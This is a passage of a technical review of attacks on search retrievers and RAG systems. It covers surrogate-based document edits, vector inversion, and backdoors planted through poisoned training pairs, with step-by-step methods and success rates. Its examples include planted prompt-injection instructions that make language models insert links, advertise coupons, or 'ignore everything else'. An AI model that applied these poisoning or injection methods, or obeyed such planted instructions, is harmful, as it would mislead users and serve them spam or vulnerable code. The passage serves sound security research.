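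| MCARA | 92.3% | 66.5% | 50.2% | 43.5% | 28.1% | 24.4% |

MCARA did best in every column, but stuffing, which needs no surrogate, came close in several. The gap in the top 100 was 4 points for easy documents and 14 for hard ones. For middle documents in the top 10, it was less than one point. MCARA's advantage over stuffing is therefore mostly in hard documents and in stealth, since spam filters catch stuffed pages far more often.

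These rates describe the retriever's ranking, before the reranker reorders it. When Liu and colleagues passed the successful documents to the reranker, those from a random mix of the three difficulty levels ranked 79th out of 100 on average, and only 2.1% reached the top 10. None of the hard documents did. A user who looks only at the first page would rarely see the attacker's document.

Even with the target's own weights, MCARA put only 33.3% of the mixed documents into the retriever's top 10, so hidden weights were not its main limitation. GASLITE's text always ranked first when it had the same access to other retrievers, most likely because GASLITE can write any words, while MCARA may only swap synonyms in an existing page.

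### Why attacks on rerankers lost to stuffing

Liu and colleagues attribute the weak results of PRADA and PAT to the difference in architecture between rerankers and dense retrievers. A reranker reads the query and the document together, so an attacker can look for words in the document that interact strongly with words in the query. Against a dense retriever, the attacker has to move the document's vector relative to millions of others, and changing a few well-matched words may barely move it.

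They support this with a second experiment, in which they used PRADA to attack the reranker and then gave the edited documents to the retriever. The edits raised 96.7% of the documents in the reranker's ranking. In the retriever, 55.7% of the edited documents fell in rank and 38.6% dropped off the candidate list. An attacker who optimises only for the reranker can therefore lose the place on the candidate list that the original document already had.

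The experiment shows that the two models respond to different edits, but that doesn't fully explain why stuffing worked better. Bigdeli and colleagues ran PRADA and PAT against a reranker, the kind of model these attacks were designed for, and adding query words still worked better. Putting the query at the start of the document moved 86.9% of documents from ranks 51–100 into the top 10. PAT moved 30.6% and PRADA 3.5%, even with a surrogate trained on the victim's rankings.

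Differences in what each attack is allowed to do may explain much of this. Stuffing can use the query's own words, whereas PRADA has to replace words already in the document with synonyms. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, PAT could add only 10 tokens to a web document, while the other attacks could change 50 words.

### What the "black box" still gives the attacker

MCARA's attacker cannot see the model, but still needs a good deal of access:

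- **Long result lists.** The attacker sees 100 or 1,000 results for every query, including thousands of queries used only for training the surrogate. A RAG system typically retrieves 5 to 10 documents and may show none of them.
- **The text of the corpus.** To find counter-viewers, the attacker has to search the corpus for the target document's neighbours, which means holding a copy and encoding it with the surrogate.
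- **The exact query.** Liu and colleagues did not test other wordings. Li and colleagues, who reran HotFlip, object that attackers can't rely on knowing users' queries in advance, especially in systems that protect privacy.
- **A page in the corpus that the attacker can edit.** A website owner has this, but an outsider to a company's internal document store does not.

Some of these assumptions are plausible for a public search engine, since much of the web is open to anyone and a marketer can guess popular queries. The assumption that an attacker can get long result lists is harder to justify, and later attacks have concentrated on it.

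### A surrogate for a system that retrieves three documents

*The Silent Saboteur* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attacks RAG systems that retrieve only three documents per question. The attacker obtains those documents by prompting the language model to print them instead of answering. An operator could block this, but many systems show their sources anyway.

With only three results per query, the attacker has few near misses to learn from, so Song and colleagues train the surrogate in two stages. The first stage uses 6,837 queries, with the three retrieved documents as positives and random documents as negatives. This teaches the surrogate to tell relevant documents from unrelated ones, but not to separate the third-best document from the tenth.

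The second stage uses the half-trained surrogate to find harder examples. For each query, the attacker takes the surrogate's own top 20 and removes any documents that the target returned. What remains are documents that the surrogate likes and the target does not. Training then pushes the scores into a fixed order: the target's three documents first, in their original order, then these disputed documents, then random ones. Whenever document a should outrank document b, the loss is:

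$$\max\left(0,\; m-\left[R(q,a)-R(q,b)\right]\right)$$

R is the surrogate's score and m is the gap the attacker wants between the two documents' scores. If m is 0.2 and a leads by 0.1, the loss is 0.1. Once a leads by 0.2 or more, the loss is zero and that pair has no further effect.

Song and colleagues found that about 20 samples were enough for the second stage. They tested the surrogate on factual questions from MS MARCO and on controversial topics from an encyclopedia's collection of pro and con arguments. After the first stage, the surrogate returned 27% of the target's top three documents for the factual questions and 48% for the controversial topics. After the second stage, these figures rose to 59% and 88%.

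The figure of 20 doesn't include the 6,837 queries the attacker needs for the first stage. Song and colleagues think collecting several thousand queries is feasible in practice, and suggest having a language model write training pairs where it isn't.

### Editing a document one word at a time

The attack, ReGENT, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions work. At each step it picks a position in the document, and a small neural network chooses the replacement word. The reward increases if the surrogate scores the document higher and if a language model's answer draws more on the document. A penalty applies if the new text strays too far from the original meaning.

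ReGENT got the edited document into the top three for 65% of the factual questions and 79% of the controversial ones. With only the first-stage surrogate, the rates were 30% and 36%, so most of the gap came from the few extra samples. When Llama 3 8B wrote the answers, they changed as the attacker wanted for 45% of the factual questions and 47% of the controversial ones. ReGENT altered about four or five words per document on average.

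Two features of the test made retrieval easier than in MCARA's hard cases. For the factual questions, GPT-4o wrote a new document on the right topic containing the false answer, and the attacker used it if it ranked anywhere outside the top three. For the controversial topics, the attacker tried several suitable documents until one succeeded. The 79% is therefore a rate per topic, after as many attempts as the candidate list allowed.

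Cruder attacks were again better at getting retrieved. A short statement of the false answer entered the top three for 84% of the factual questions and 88% of the controversial ones. But the language model adopted that answer less often, so the attack changed the final answer in only 40% and 38% of cases. For factual questions, ReGENT also beat documents that gave the language model direct orders, but for controversial topics, a document telling the model to ignore everything else succeeded 98% of the time, twice ReGENT's rate.

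A published example suggests that ReGENT works partly by stuffing query words into the document. The query was "What organ produces enzymes that can digest fats?", and the attacker wanted the answer "liver" instead of "pancreas". ReGENT changed "a critical organ" to "a that organ" and "dietary fats" to "dietary produces". Four of its six changes inserted "that" or "produces", both query words. The edited document entered the top three, and the model's answer named both the pancreas and the liver.

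### Using the results as new queries

Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SentAttack*, criticise earlier attacks for assuming that the attacker can see 100 or 1,000 results per query. Their attacker sees only ten, and submits each of those documents as a new query, which returns up to 100 further results. The attacker then trains the surrogate, taking positives from the original ten results and hard negatives from the wider set.

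This avoids long result lists but takes 11 requests per training query instead of one. To prepare an attack on a single target query, Wei and colleagues repeat the process until they have enough related documents. Attack results stopped improving at around 500 for web documents and 900 to 1,000 for passages. At ten documents returned per request, that takes at least 50 to 100 requests for one target query, and each request submits an entire document. A public search box might accept this, but the traffic would look unusual.

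Training the surrogate on the extra results helped only modestly. On mixed web documents, SentAttack reached the retriever's top 10 35.2% of the time with those results, compared with 32.1% with a surrogate trained on random negatives alone. With the target's own weights, it reached the top 10 38.8% of the time.

The second change is to the edits. Swapping synonyms rarely rescues a document that has little to do with the query, so SentAttack first adds a whole passage. The attacker clusters the collected documents, takes five that sit at the centres of dense clusters, and makes five candidates by appending one of them to the target document. A search over synonyms then adjusts each candidate to lower:

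$$O=\lambda\,\lVert E(d)-c\rVert^2+(1-\lambda)\left[1-\cos\left(E(d),E(q)\right)\right]$$

The first term keeps the combined document d close to c, the vector of the appended document, and the second pulls d towards the query. Wei and colleagues set λ to 0.4, which gives the second term slightly more weight.

Appending text works because an encoder's vector for two joined texts is often roughly a weighted average of their separate vectors. In the toy case from the first section, the query was (1, 0), document T was at (0.2, 0.9) and document A was at (0.9, 0.1). If the attacker appends a text like A to T, and the two are equally long, the result is near (0.55, 0.5). T's score rises from 0.2 to about 0.55, which is still below B's 0.7, so the synonyms have to raise it the rest of the way.

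The share of web documents that reached the top 10 shows the same division of labour:

| Attack | Easy | Middle | Hard | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentAttack, appended text only | 27.4% | 15.8% | 4.5% | 15.8% |
| SentAttack, synonyms only | 47.2% | 32.8% | 15.6% | 29.8% |
| SentAttack, both | 55.4% | 51.9% | 34.9% | 36.1% |
| MCARA, as given by Wei and colleagues | 43.5% | 28.1% | 24.4% | 32.0% |

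Appending text does little by itself for hard documents, but adding it to synonym substitution more than doubles that method's success. Of the easy documents that passed the retriever, 13.5% of SentAttack's reached the reranker's top 10, compared with 5.4% of MCARA's.

The comparison may be unreliable. Wei and colleagues probably copied MCARA's rates for easy, middle and hard documents from the 2023 paper instead of rerunning the attack, because the rates are identical even though Wei and colleagues sampled 300 queries and Liu and colleagues 500. If so, the two methods faced different queries. Wei and colleagues also appear to have miscopied a passage result, listing MCARA at 20.1% for easy passages in the top 100, where Liu and colleagues had reported 32.9%.

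The mixed column also has an odd figure. Wei and colleagues built the column from a random third of the documents in the other three, so each mixed rate should be close to the average of the other three rates in its row. Every row is within about two points of that average except the full SentAttack, which averages 47.4% but has a reported mixed rate of 36.1%. Wei and colleagues don't explain the gap. If the mixed figure is right, SentAttack leads MCARA by about four points in the top 10.

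In Wei and colleagues' worked example, for the query "hillsborough community college president", the appended passages were mostly dictionary definitions, such as explanations of the verb "linger", apparently because repeatedly using documents as queries had led away from the subject. They report that appending these passages still raised the documents' ranks substantially, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the passages represent topics related to the query.

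### When a gain on the copy carries over

Wei and colleagues also try to prove that a gain on the surrogate survives on the target. They assume that the two models' vectors for any text differ by at most δ, and that the vector of a joined text differs from the weighted average by at most η. All vectors have length one. If the appended document makes up a share α of the new text, the gain in the target's score is then at least:

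$$\alpha\, E(q)\cdot\left(c-E(d_t)\right)-\eta-2\delta$$

Here d_t is the original document and E is the surrogate's encoder. The first term is positive whenever the appended document matches the query better than the original, and a longer appended text makes it larger. The other terms are losses from imperfect averaging and from the surrogate's imperfect imitation of the hidden retriever.

The last term should be 4δ, because a gain is the difference between the scores before and after the edit, and under these assumptions each score can be off by 2δ. More importantly, nobody has measured δ. Two retrievers trained separately can produce nearly identical rankings from quite different vectors, because only the dot products within each model matter. The bound explains why appending text is a sensible first move, but an attacker can't use it to determine whether a particular surrogate is good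 enough.

### Doing without the victim's data

Bigdeli and colleagues object to this approach because training a surrogate on the victim's results takes thousands of queries, which the operator may not allow, and the attacker has to start again whenever the operator changes the model. Attacks that depend on such a surrogate also become much less effective without it. When Bigdeli and colleagues replaced a surrogate trained on the victim's rankings with a model trained on public questions and answers, PAT's success rate in reaching the top 10 fell from 30.6% to 2.7%.

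EMPRA targets rerankers. It takes each sentence of the document and moves its vector in small steps towards that of a relevant text, such as the query or the top-ranked document. A language model then turns the shifted vector back into a sentence. The attacker inserts each new sentence at every possible position in the document and keeps the version with the best combined score for relevance and how well the text flows.

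EMPRA uses a second model to supply the relevance score. Any public ranking model can fill this role, but EMPRA's best-known results come from a surrogate trained on the victim model's outputs for 6,837 queries. The table shows how often documents reached the reranker's top 10.

| Attack and source of the relevance score | From ranks 51–100 | From ranks 996–1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| EMPRA, surrogate trained on 6,837 victim queries | 95.6% | 64.9% |
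| EMPRA, surrogate trained on 200 victim queries | 83.1% | 47.5% |
| EMPRA, four models trained on other public data | 74.3–85.2% | 35.1–47.6% |
| Query placed at the start of the document | 86.9% | 47.8% |

Public models did about as well as a surrogate trained on 200 victim queries, which supports the claim that an attacker can manage without the victim's data. But none of the four beat simply pasting in the query. Without the victim's data, EMPRA therefore gives the attacker more natural text than pasting does, but not a higher rank.

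The results are also weak evidence about dense retrieval, because the keyword formula BM25 chose the 1,000 candidates before the attack began and the edited documents never had to be retrieved. When attackers build a surrogate for a dense retriever without querying the target, success depends on whether retrievers are similar enough to one another.

### Writing a document to match a vector

An attacker can also work without the model's weights or a surrogate by buying embeddings through a commercial API. If the attacker knows which model the target uses, they can use these embeddings to measure exactly how close any text is to any query.

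Vec2Text reconstructs text from the vectors an embedding model produces. Morris and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to show that a stolen vector can expose the private text behind it. It uses two models based on the language model T5. The first generates an initial text from the vector. The second compares that text's vector with the original and revises the text to bring the two vectors closer, repeating this as often as necessary. Training requires many pairs of texts and vectors, but no weights or gradients from the embedding model.

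In *Understanding and Mitigating the Threat of Vec2Text to Dense Retrieval Systems*, Zhuang, Koopman and colleagues (2024) turned this into a poisoning attack. Like GASLITE, the attack targets the mean of the query vectors, but it uses Vec2Text to generate a text for that point directly instead of searching for words. To cover many subjects, the attacker groups similar queries and generates one passage from each group's mean vector.

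Zhuang and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions with GTR-base, a public retriever. The table gives the share of test queries for which an attacker passage reached the top 10. The last column uses a vector placed exactly at each mean instead of a text passage.

| Passages | HotFlip | Vec2Text | Vector placed at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| 100 | not run | 6.1% | 49.3% |
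| 1,000 | not run | 26.8% | 77.9% |

With ten passages, the attack had almost no effect on the top 10 results. It becomes a threat only with many more passages, which Vec2Text can generate quickly. Once trained, Vec2Text took five seconds per passage on one H100 GPU. HotFlip took about two hours per passage on the same hardware, so Zhuang and colleagues did not use it to generate 100 or more.

Vec2Text saves less time once training is included. Training it for one embedding model took about five days on that processor, enough time for HotFlip to generate 60 passages. Li and colleagues later made HotFlip about 16 times faster, which raises the break-even point to nearly 1,000 passages if the same speed-up holds on this hardware. Vec2Text still has the advantage of working on models whose weights are secret.

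The texts also fell well short of their targets. One Vec2Text passage read "when does the 7 episode season of the new two come out" and had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the intended mean, while HotFlip's gibberish reached 0.96. Because the mean vector determines the whole passage, this form of the attack can crowd out good results but can't promote a product or spread a particular claim.

In a follow-up later that year, *Does Vec2Text Pose a New Corpus Poisoning Threat?*, Zhuang, Koopman and Zuccon (2024) concluded that the threat can be serious "under certain conditions". *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) extends the Vec2Text inversion method to newer commercial models with paid interfaces, though to recover private text rather than to poison a corpus.

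An attacker who can buy vectors may no longer need Vec2Text for poisoning. The attack on OpenAI's embedding model in *TROPT* used random search, which changes some words, requests the new vector from the interface, and keeps the change if the vector moves closer to the mean query. This avoids five days of training. Only part of each passage needs optimising, so the rest can carry the attacker's message.

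## Backdoors planted through poisoned training pairs

The attacks described so far change documents but not the retriever. Other attacks target the retriever's training data. Because the contrastive loss treats every training pair as correct, an attacker who alters enough pairs can teach the retriever an extra rule, such as matching queries that contain a certain word with documents that contain a certain mark.

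*Backdooring Neural Code Search* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker who can alter some training data but doesn't control training or know the model's architecture or settings. This kind of attack isn't "white-box", since it needs no weights or gradients, and "black-box" is misleading because it suggests an outsider who can only send queries. The attack works only if the victim trains on the attacker's data. Usually the attacker must also get documents into the corpus, because the backdoor has no effect until the retriever has a marked document to find.

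### Correct pairs and false pairs

In mislabelled poisoning, the attacker pairs a query with a document that doesn't answer it. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker leaves every query with its correct document and only adds a trigger, either to the document alone or to both the query and the document.

Clean-label pairs are more likely than false pairs to pass a check of the training data, because the document does answer the query. A false pair looks wrong to a careful reader, and a good reranker would probably give it a low score.

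Clean-label poisoning is harder to make work, however. The retriever can already match a query to its correct document by meaning, so learning the mark does little to lower its loss. With a false pair, the meaning of the two texts doesn't help, so the retriever has to learn the attacker's association to lower its loss.

Researchers used the clean-label method on code search, where a dense retriever returns code for a task that a programmer describes, before anyone applied it to ordinary text. In a 2022 attack by Wan and colleagues, which Sun and colleagues used as their baseline, the attacker picks a common query word such as "file" and adds a few lines of harmless logging code to the programs paired with queries containing it. After training, the retriever ranks any program with those lines, including one with security flaws, higher for "file" queries. *BadCS* (2023) describes the same pattern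 of a keyword in the query and a trigger in the paired code.

Sun and colleagues used a smaller mark in their attack, BADCODE, which adds a short string to the name of one function or variable. They chose strings that often occur in code for the target word but rarely in code for other common query words. When the target word was "file", these strings moved marked code from the middle of the ranking to an average of 21% of the way down, while random strings moved it only to 45%.

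In the main experiment, BADCODE altered about 5–12% of the training pairs, depending on the target word. The table shows averages over three target words and two retrievers. The marked code started halfway down the list, and lower values for its average position mean that it ranks closer to the top and the attack is stronger.

| Retriever | Average position of marked code | Marked code in the top 5 |
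|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 47.4% | not reported |
| Poisoned with fixed logging code | 27.7% | 0.03% |
| Poisoned with BADCODE, one fixed string | 11.1% | 1.6% |

In the control (first row), adding the mark hardly changed the code's rank in an unpoisoned retriever, so the poisoned training caused nearly all of the rise.

A position of 11% means about 110th place in a list of 1,000, which is still far from the first page. The attack did much better when the flawed code already ranked near the top. Code that started in 11th place reached the top 5 for 40.1% of queries with BADCODE and 20.8% with the logging code.

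### Grammar errors as a trigger

Long and colleagues applied the clean-label method to passages of ordinary text in *Whispers in Grammars*, with grammar errors as the mark. Users set off the backdoor by accident whenever they make a mistake, so the attacker does not have to get an unusual word into anyone's query. The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker collects real mistakes from NUCLE, a corpus of writing by learners of English, and lists the wrong forms that people use in place of each word.
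2. The attacker takes 20% of the training pairs and adds mistakes to both the query and its correct passage, at an error rate of 10%.
3. The victim trains the retriever on the whole set in the usual way.
4. The attacker places 10,000 passages with similar mistakes in a corpus of 21 million, a share of 0.048%.
5. A user types a faulty question, such as "What college do John Nash went to?", and the retriever favours passages with mistakes in them.

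The retriever learns the backdoor through the contrastive loss. For a poisoned query, the correct passage contains errors and most of the negatives don't, so the retriever can lower its loss by moving queries with errors closer to passages with errors. For a clean query, any passage with errors among the negatives is a wrong answer, so the retriever also learns to keep clean queries away from such passages, which keeps the backdoor inactive on clean queries.

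Long and colleagues tested the attack on DPR with five question-answering datasets. The table gives the share of queries for which the poisoned retriever returned at least one planted passage.

| Dataset | Training questions | Clean queries, top 5 | Queries with errors, top 5 | Queries with errors, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuratedTREC | 1,100 | 0.4% | 8.8% | 31.1% |
| WebQuestions | 2,400 | 0.3% | 12.5% | 35.3% |
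| Natural Questions | 58,900 | 0.5% | 18.9% | 46.0% |
| TriviaQA | 60,400 | 0.8% | 41.9% | 73.5% |
| SQuAD | 70,100 | 1.5% | 52.2% | 74.0% |

If planted passages were as likely to be retrieved as any others, one would appear in the top 5 for about 0.24% of queries. The poisoned retriever returns one slightly more often than that on clean queries and far more often on faulty ones.

Success rates differ sixfold between datasets, and the larger the training set, the higher the rate. Poisoning 20% of the training pairs means about 220 poisoned pairs in CuratedTREC and 14,000 in SQuAD, so their number may matter as well as their share. But the datasets also differ in how well an unpoisoned retriever performs. It puts the right passage in the top 5 for only 33% of SQuAD questions, compared with at least 59% for the other datasets, so planted passages have weaker competition in SQuAD.

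Long and colleagues also varied the poisoned share on WebQuestions from 5% to 50%. Success generally rose with the share, except between 15% and 30%, and peaked at 50%. They warn that a victim could easily notice poisoning on that scale.

In these figures, an attack counts as successful if any of the 10,000 planted passages appeared. The attacker does not choose which one, and it may be unrelated to the question. For the question about John Nash's college, the poisoned retriever returned a passage about someone named Adam who did speech and debate in high school. On Natural Questions, the correct passage was also in the top 5 in more than a quarter of the successful cases.

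The attack therefore suits someone who wants to spread spam or abuse widely better than someone who wants to give a false answer to a particular question. To test the first use, Long and colleagues planted 100 film reviews with added errors in a smaller corpus of 210,000 passages. A review reached the top 25 for 14.5% of faulty queries, slightly more than the 11.8% for planted passages in the style of Wikipedia.

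Some grammatical errors worked better as triggers than others. When the attack used only one type of error at a time, top-5 success was 20.4% for verb forms, 13.2% for articles and determiners, 9.0% for noun forms and 2.2% for prepositions. Replacing words with synonyms, which needn't introduce an error, reached 20.2%. The retriever may therefore be learning to match unusual wording in general, including bad grammar.

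How often users would trigger the backdoor is uncertain. Long and colleagues cite 39 mistakes per 100 words in social media posts and 13.5 in emails, and infer that errors are common in search queries too, but they have no data on queries themselves. If errors are that common, an operator who tests the retriever on real user queries would also trigger the backdoor often.

### The missing control

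A faulty query might attract faulty passages even without poisoned training, because both can contain the same odd word forms. To measure the backdoor's own effect, researchers need to run the same faulty queries on an unpoisoned retriever. Long and colleagues did not report this test for DPR, and their main tables show the unpoisoned DPR only on clean queries.

They did report the control for Contriever in an appendix. They trained a clean and a poisoned version for just 1,000 steps, gave both faulty queries, and measured how often each returned a planted passage.

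| Retriever | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Contriever | 0.4% | 1.6% | 3.5% | 8.9% |
| Poisoned Contriever | 3.2% | 8.9% | 15.9% | 35.5% |

Poisoned training multiplied the success rate by between four and eight, so the backdoor is real. But even the clean Contriever returned a planted passage in the top 25 for 8.9% of queries, compared with about 1.2% expected by chance if planted passages again made up 0.048% of the corpus. Planting faulty passages therefore appears to be a weak attack even without poisoned training.

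If DPR behaves like Contriever, poisoned training accounts for most of the 18.9% on Natural Questions and nearly all of the 52.2% on SQuAD. That assumption is a guess, because the two retrievers responded very differently to attack in other studies.

The missing control also affects the reported damage to ordinary retrieval. On Natural Questions, the poisoned DPR put the right passage in the top 5 for 67.4% of clean queries and 47.9% of faulty ones. Errors make a query harder for any retriever, so part of that drop would have happened without the attack. On clean queries, the poisoned DPR did almost as well as the unpoisoned one, which scored 68.5%. Poisoning hurt Contriever more, lowering its nDCG@10 from 28.9 to 27.1.

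### Why hard negatives help the attacker

Hard negatives usually make a retriever better, but Long and colleagues found that they also make it easier to poison. The contrastive loss causes this added vulnerability.

Take a poisoned pair early in training, when the retriever cannot yet tell passages apart by content and gives them all the same score. Suppose it then learns a bonus s, which it adds to the score whenever the query and the passage both contain errors. If there are N negatives and m of them contain errors, the loss with τ = 1 is:

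$$L(s)=\log\left(1+m+(N-m)\,e^{-s}\right)$$

Without the bonus, the loss is log(1 + N). As the bonus grows, the clean negatives contribute less to the sum and the loss falls towards log(1 + m). It can't fall below that because the bonus raises the scores of faulty negatives as much as the score of the correct passage.

In the main experiment, each query had 127 in-batch negatives, which are the correct passages for other queries, and 128 hard negatives chosen by BM25. With 20% of pairs poisoned, about 25 of the in-batch negatives contained errors. The bonus could therefore lower the loss from 5.5 to 3.3, and the retriever had to learn content to lower it further. If a trainer used only the 128 hard negatives, almost none would contain errors, because BM25 picks them mostly from clean text. The bonus alone could then lower the loss from 4.9 to nearly zero.

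To check this, Long and colleagues trained retrievers on WebQuestions with different sets of negatives. In two runs, they removed poisoned passages from the negatives. The rates below are for planted passages in the top 5.

| Negatives | Poisoned passages among the negatives | Queries with errors | Clean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 in-batch | yes | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| 127 in-batch | removed | 8.4% | 1.0% |
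| 63 in-batch, 64 hard | yes | 10.3% | 0.3% |
| 63 in-batch, 64 hard | removed | 50.1% | 7.2% |
| 127 in-batch, 128 hard | yes | 12.5% | 0.3% |
| 128 hard only | almost none | 59.9% | 14.5% |

Removing poisoned passages from the mixed set raised the attack's success rate from 10.3% to 50.1%, close to the rate with hard negatives alone. Long and colleagues conclude that poisoned passages weaken the attack when they serve as negatives for one another, because training pushes them apart.

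That explanation is incomplete, because removing the poisoned passages made much less difference when all the negatives were in-batch. Success then rose only from 3.5% to 8.4%. In-batch negatives are mostly about other subjects, so the retriever can reject them by content and gains little from detecting errors. A hard negative resembles the correct passage, so errors become a useful way to tell the two apart. The backdoor therefore seems to need negatives that are both hard to reject by meaning and free of errors.

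The stronger backdoor is also easier to notice, because the retriever returns planted passages for clean queries too. When the negatives contain no poisoned passages, the retriever rarely or never learns that a faulty passage can be a wrong answer to a clean query. With hard negatives alone, the top 5 contained a planted passage for 14.5% of clean queries, and the top 50 for 40.9%.

The attacker cannot choose between these settings because the victim controls training. The victim could not reproduce the runs with poisoned passages removed without knowing which pairs were poisoned, so those runs show how the backdoor forms but do not estimate what an attacker would achieve. The mixed sets are closer to ordinary practice, and with them the attack succeeded for 10–13% of faulty WebQuestions queries. A trainer who used only hard negatives would be more vulnerable.

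### One topic and one document

Clop and Teglia (2024), in *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation*, use mislabelled training pairs. The attacker picks a topic and pairs queries about it with a single planted document. The topic itself is the trigger, so a user's query doesn't need to contain a mistake or a particular word.

The victim in this study fine-tunes only the query encoder and freezes the document encoder, so the document vectors stay fixed. Training moves the vectors of queries about the topic towards the planted document's vector. The backdoored encoder in the first section's toy case worked similarly.

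Because the poisoned pairs train the retriever to return the attacker's document, the attacker can fill the document with instructions to the language model that writes the answer. Clop and Teglia instructed the model to insert a link in the answer when the query was about Alzheimer's disease, and to advertise a food delivery service with a coupon code when it was about nutrition.

The researchers compared the backdoor with corpus poisoning on the same topics. To poison the corpus, they had ChatGPT write passages on each topic, added the malicious instructions and inserted a small set of these documents. The retriever was GTE-large-en-v1.5, and the two corpora were NFCorpus, with 3,633 medical documents, and HotpotQA, with more than 5 million documents on all subjects. The table shows how often a poisoned document was retrieved.

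| Topic | Corpus | Backdoor, first place | Corpus poisoning, first place | Corpus poisoning, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | NFCorpus | 100% | 63% | 99% |
| Alzheimer's disease | HotpotQA | 99% | 17% | 91% |
| Nutrition | NFCorpus | 97% | 14% | 46% |
| Nutrition | HotpotQA | 98% | 6% | 44% |

The backdoor put its document first almost every time. Corpus poisoning nearly matched it on Alzheimer's disease when the retriever returned 20 documents, but not on nutrition. Clop and Teglia attribute the difference to the breadth of the topic. Queries about Alzheimer's disease nearly always contain the name, whereas queries about nutrition share no single keyword, so a passage written to match one query may be far from another in the embedding space. Poisoned training avoids this problem because it can teach the retriever to embed many different queries in the same place.

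However, the comparison favours the backdoor because the rival documents were ordinary text, not optimised against the retriever. Such optimisation made a large difference in Ben-Tov and Sharif's concept tests. The backdoor beat plain topical text, but a comparison with GASLITE on the same retriever might produce a quite different result.

Even when the retriever ranked the document first, the answer did not always change. The table gives the share of NFCorpus queries for which the language model followed the planted instructions after reading ten documents.

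| Topic | Language model | Backdoor | Corpus poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | Llama 3 | 95% | 95% |
| Alzheimer's disease | Mistral | 99% | 94% |
| Alzheimer's disease | Vicuna | 17% | 19% |
| Nutrition | Llama 3 | 96% | 37% |
| Nutrition | Mistral | 91% | 25% |
| Nutrition | Vicuna | 71% | 22% |

The backdoor did far better than corpus poisoning on the broad topic with every language model, but it had no clear advantage on the narrow topic. Corpus poisoning may have made up for its lower ranking there by using several documents, which can repeat an instruction, while the backdoor used only one. Clop and Teglia plan to test a backdoor that retrieves several copies.

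The poisoned data did not damage performance on ordinary queries. On NFCorpus, the first result was relevant for 48% of these queries before fine-tuning, 52% after fine-tuning on clean data, and 51% or 52% after fine-tuning on poisoned data. On HotpotQA, the figure was 82% in every case. A developer who checked only these figures would conclude that the fine-tuning had worked, but trying a few queries about nutrition would probably reveal the planted document.

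The study covers only two topics and one embedding model. Clop and Teglia expect other models to behave similarly but did not test any. They do not report what share of the training pairs they poisoned, so it can't be compared with the 20% that Long and colleagues altered. An attack that uses mislabelled pairs can probably poison a smaller share, because the retriever can lower its loss on those pairs only by learning the backdoor, but this is untested.

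Clop and Teglia assume that the attacker supplies both the victim's fine-tuning dataset and a corpus containing the planted document. They consider this attack more complex than corpus poisoning because corpus poisoning doesn't require the victim to train on anything.

They make a similar criticism of the grammar attack, saying it is hard to carry out because the victim must adopt a model the attacker has already compromised. But Long and colleagues describe an attacker who alters the training data and does not know the victim's training settings. The two attacks are therefore more alike than that criticism suggests, since both need a victim who trains on poisoned pairs and a corpus containing planted text.

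### A later test in code generation

The closest thing to a later replication comes from code search. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reran BADCODE and an attack triggered by dead code, and compared them with its own attack, VenomRACG. It did not test grammar errors or ordinary prose.

Li, Lin and colleagues studied a language model that writes code after reading examples from a collection. They added ten functions with known security flaws, about 0.045% of the total, to a collection of about 22,000 Python functions. The target words were "given", "file" and "get", each of which appears in roughly 6–8% of queries. For the main comparison, the table gives the range of success rates over the three words, both when the attacker can read the collection and when they can't.

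| Attack | Flawed code in the top 5 | Flawed code in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| BADCODE | 0.2–2.3% | 0.4–4.0% |
| Dead code | 0.7–3.7% | 1.5–9.6% |
| VenomRACG | 36.6–51.3% | 51.2–66.1% |

The low rates for BADCODE are consistent with the original study, where marked code that started halfway down the list reached the top 5 only 1.6% of the time. With ten flawed functions in a collection of this size, chance would give about 0.2%, the same as BADCODE's lowest result. BADCODE, the older attack, can raise a function's rank a long way without getting it into the few results that a language model reads.

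VenomRACG differs from BADCODE mainly in where it places the mark in the training code. BADCODE preserves the meaning of the original code as far as possible, while VenomRACG tries the mark in place of each variable name, measures how far the code's vector moves and keeps the replacement that moves it furthest. The pair is still correct, since the program does what the query describes, but the code's meaning is now less useful for matching it to the query, so the retriever has to rely more on the mark.

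A test on the word "file" supports this explanation. When Li, Lin and colleagues instead replaced a name similar to the mark, the share of queries with flawed code in the top 5 fell from 50.0% to 16.5%. For an attacker who could not read the collection, it fell from 39.4% to 8.5%. Hard negatives had a similar effect in the experiments with grammar errors. In both cases, the retriever learned the attacker's mark more strongly when meaning was less useful for finding the right answer.

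The choice of flawed functions mattered less. Li, Lin and colleagues picked ones close to the centres of clusters in the collection, so they would suit many queries. With randomly chosen functions, top-5 success on "file" was still 38.5%.

Access to the collection made no consistent difference either. The attacker who could read it did better for "file" but worse for "given" and "get". The study calls this attacker "white-box", yet another meaning of the term. Its introduction also describes the headline top-5 rate of 51.3% as a white-box result, but its results table lists that figure under the attacker without access to the collection.

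The effect on the generated code was smaller than the headline figures suggest. With VenomRACG, GPT-4o wrote vulnerable code for 29.5–41.4% of the targeted queries, up from 17.6% without an attack, and DeepSeek-R1 did so for 24.4–42.2%, up from 7.6%. But the rates also rose under attacks that barely worked. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 18.4% under BADCODE, which got flawed code into the top 10 for only 0.4% of "given" queries. Something other than the planted functions must explain most of that increase, and it probably inflates VenomRACG's results too.

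In VenomRACG, the attacker also trains the retriever and publishes it for others to download. Its success rates therefore apply to training that the attacker controls, and may not hold when someone else trains on the poisoned pairs with different settings. An attacker who publishes a finished model doesn't have to predict those settings and, in the version by Xu and colleagues, doesn't have to plant anything in the corpus either.

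## Backdoors built into a retriever by its supplier

Some researchers think the realistic attacker is a supplier who publishes a retriever for others to download. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for this in *DisarmRAG*. Developers often want a version of a well-known retriever adapted to their language, field or hardware, and strangers publish many of these versions. An attacker can present a poisoned model as one of them. Safe file formats can stop a downloaded model from running hidden code, but they don't protect against harmful behaviour in the weights.

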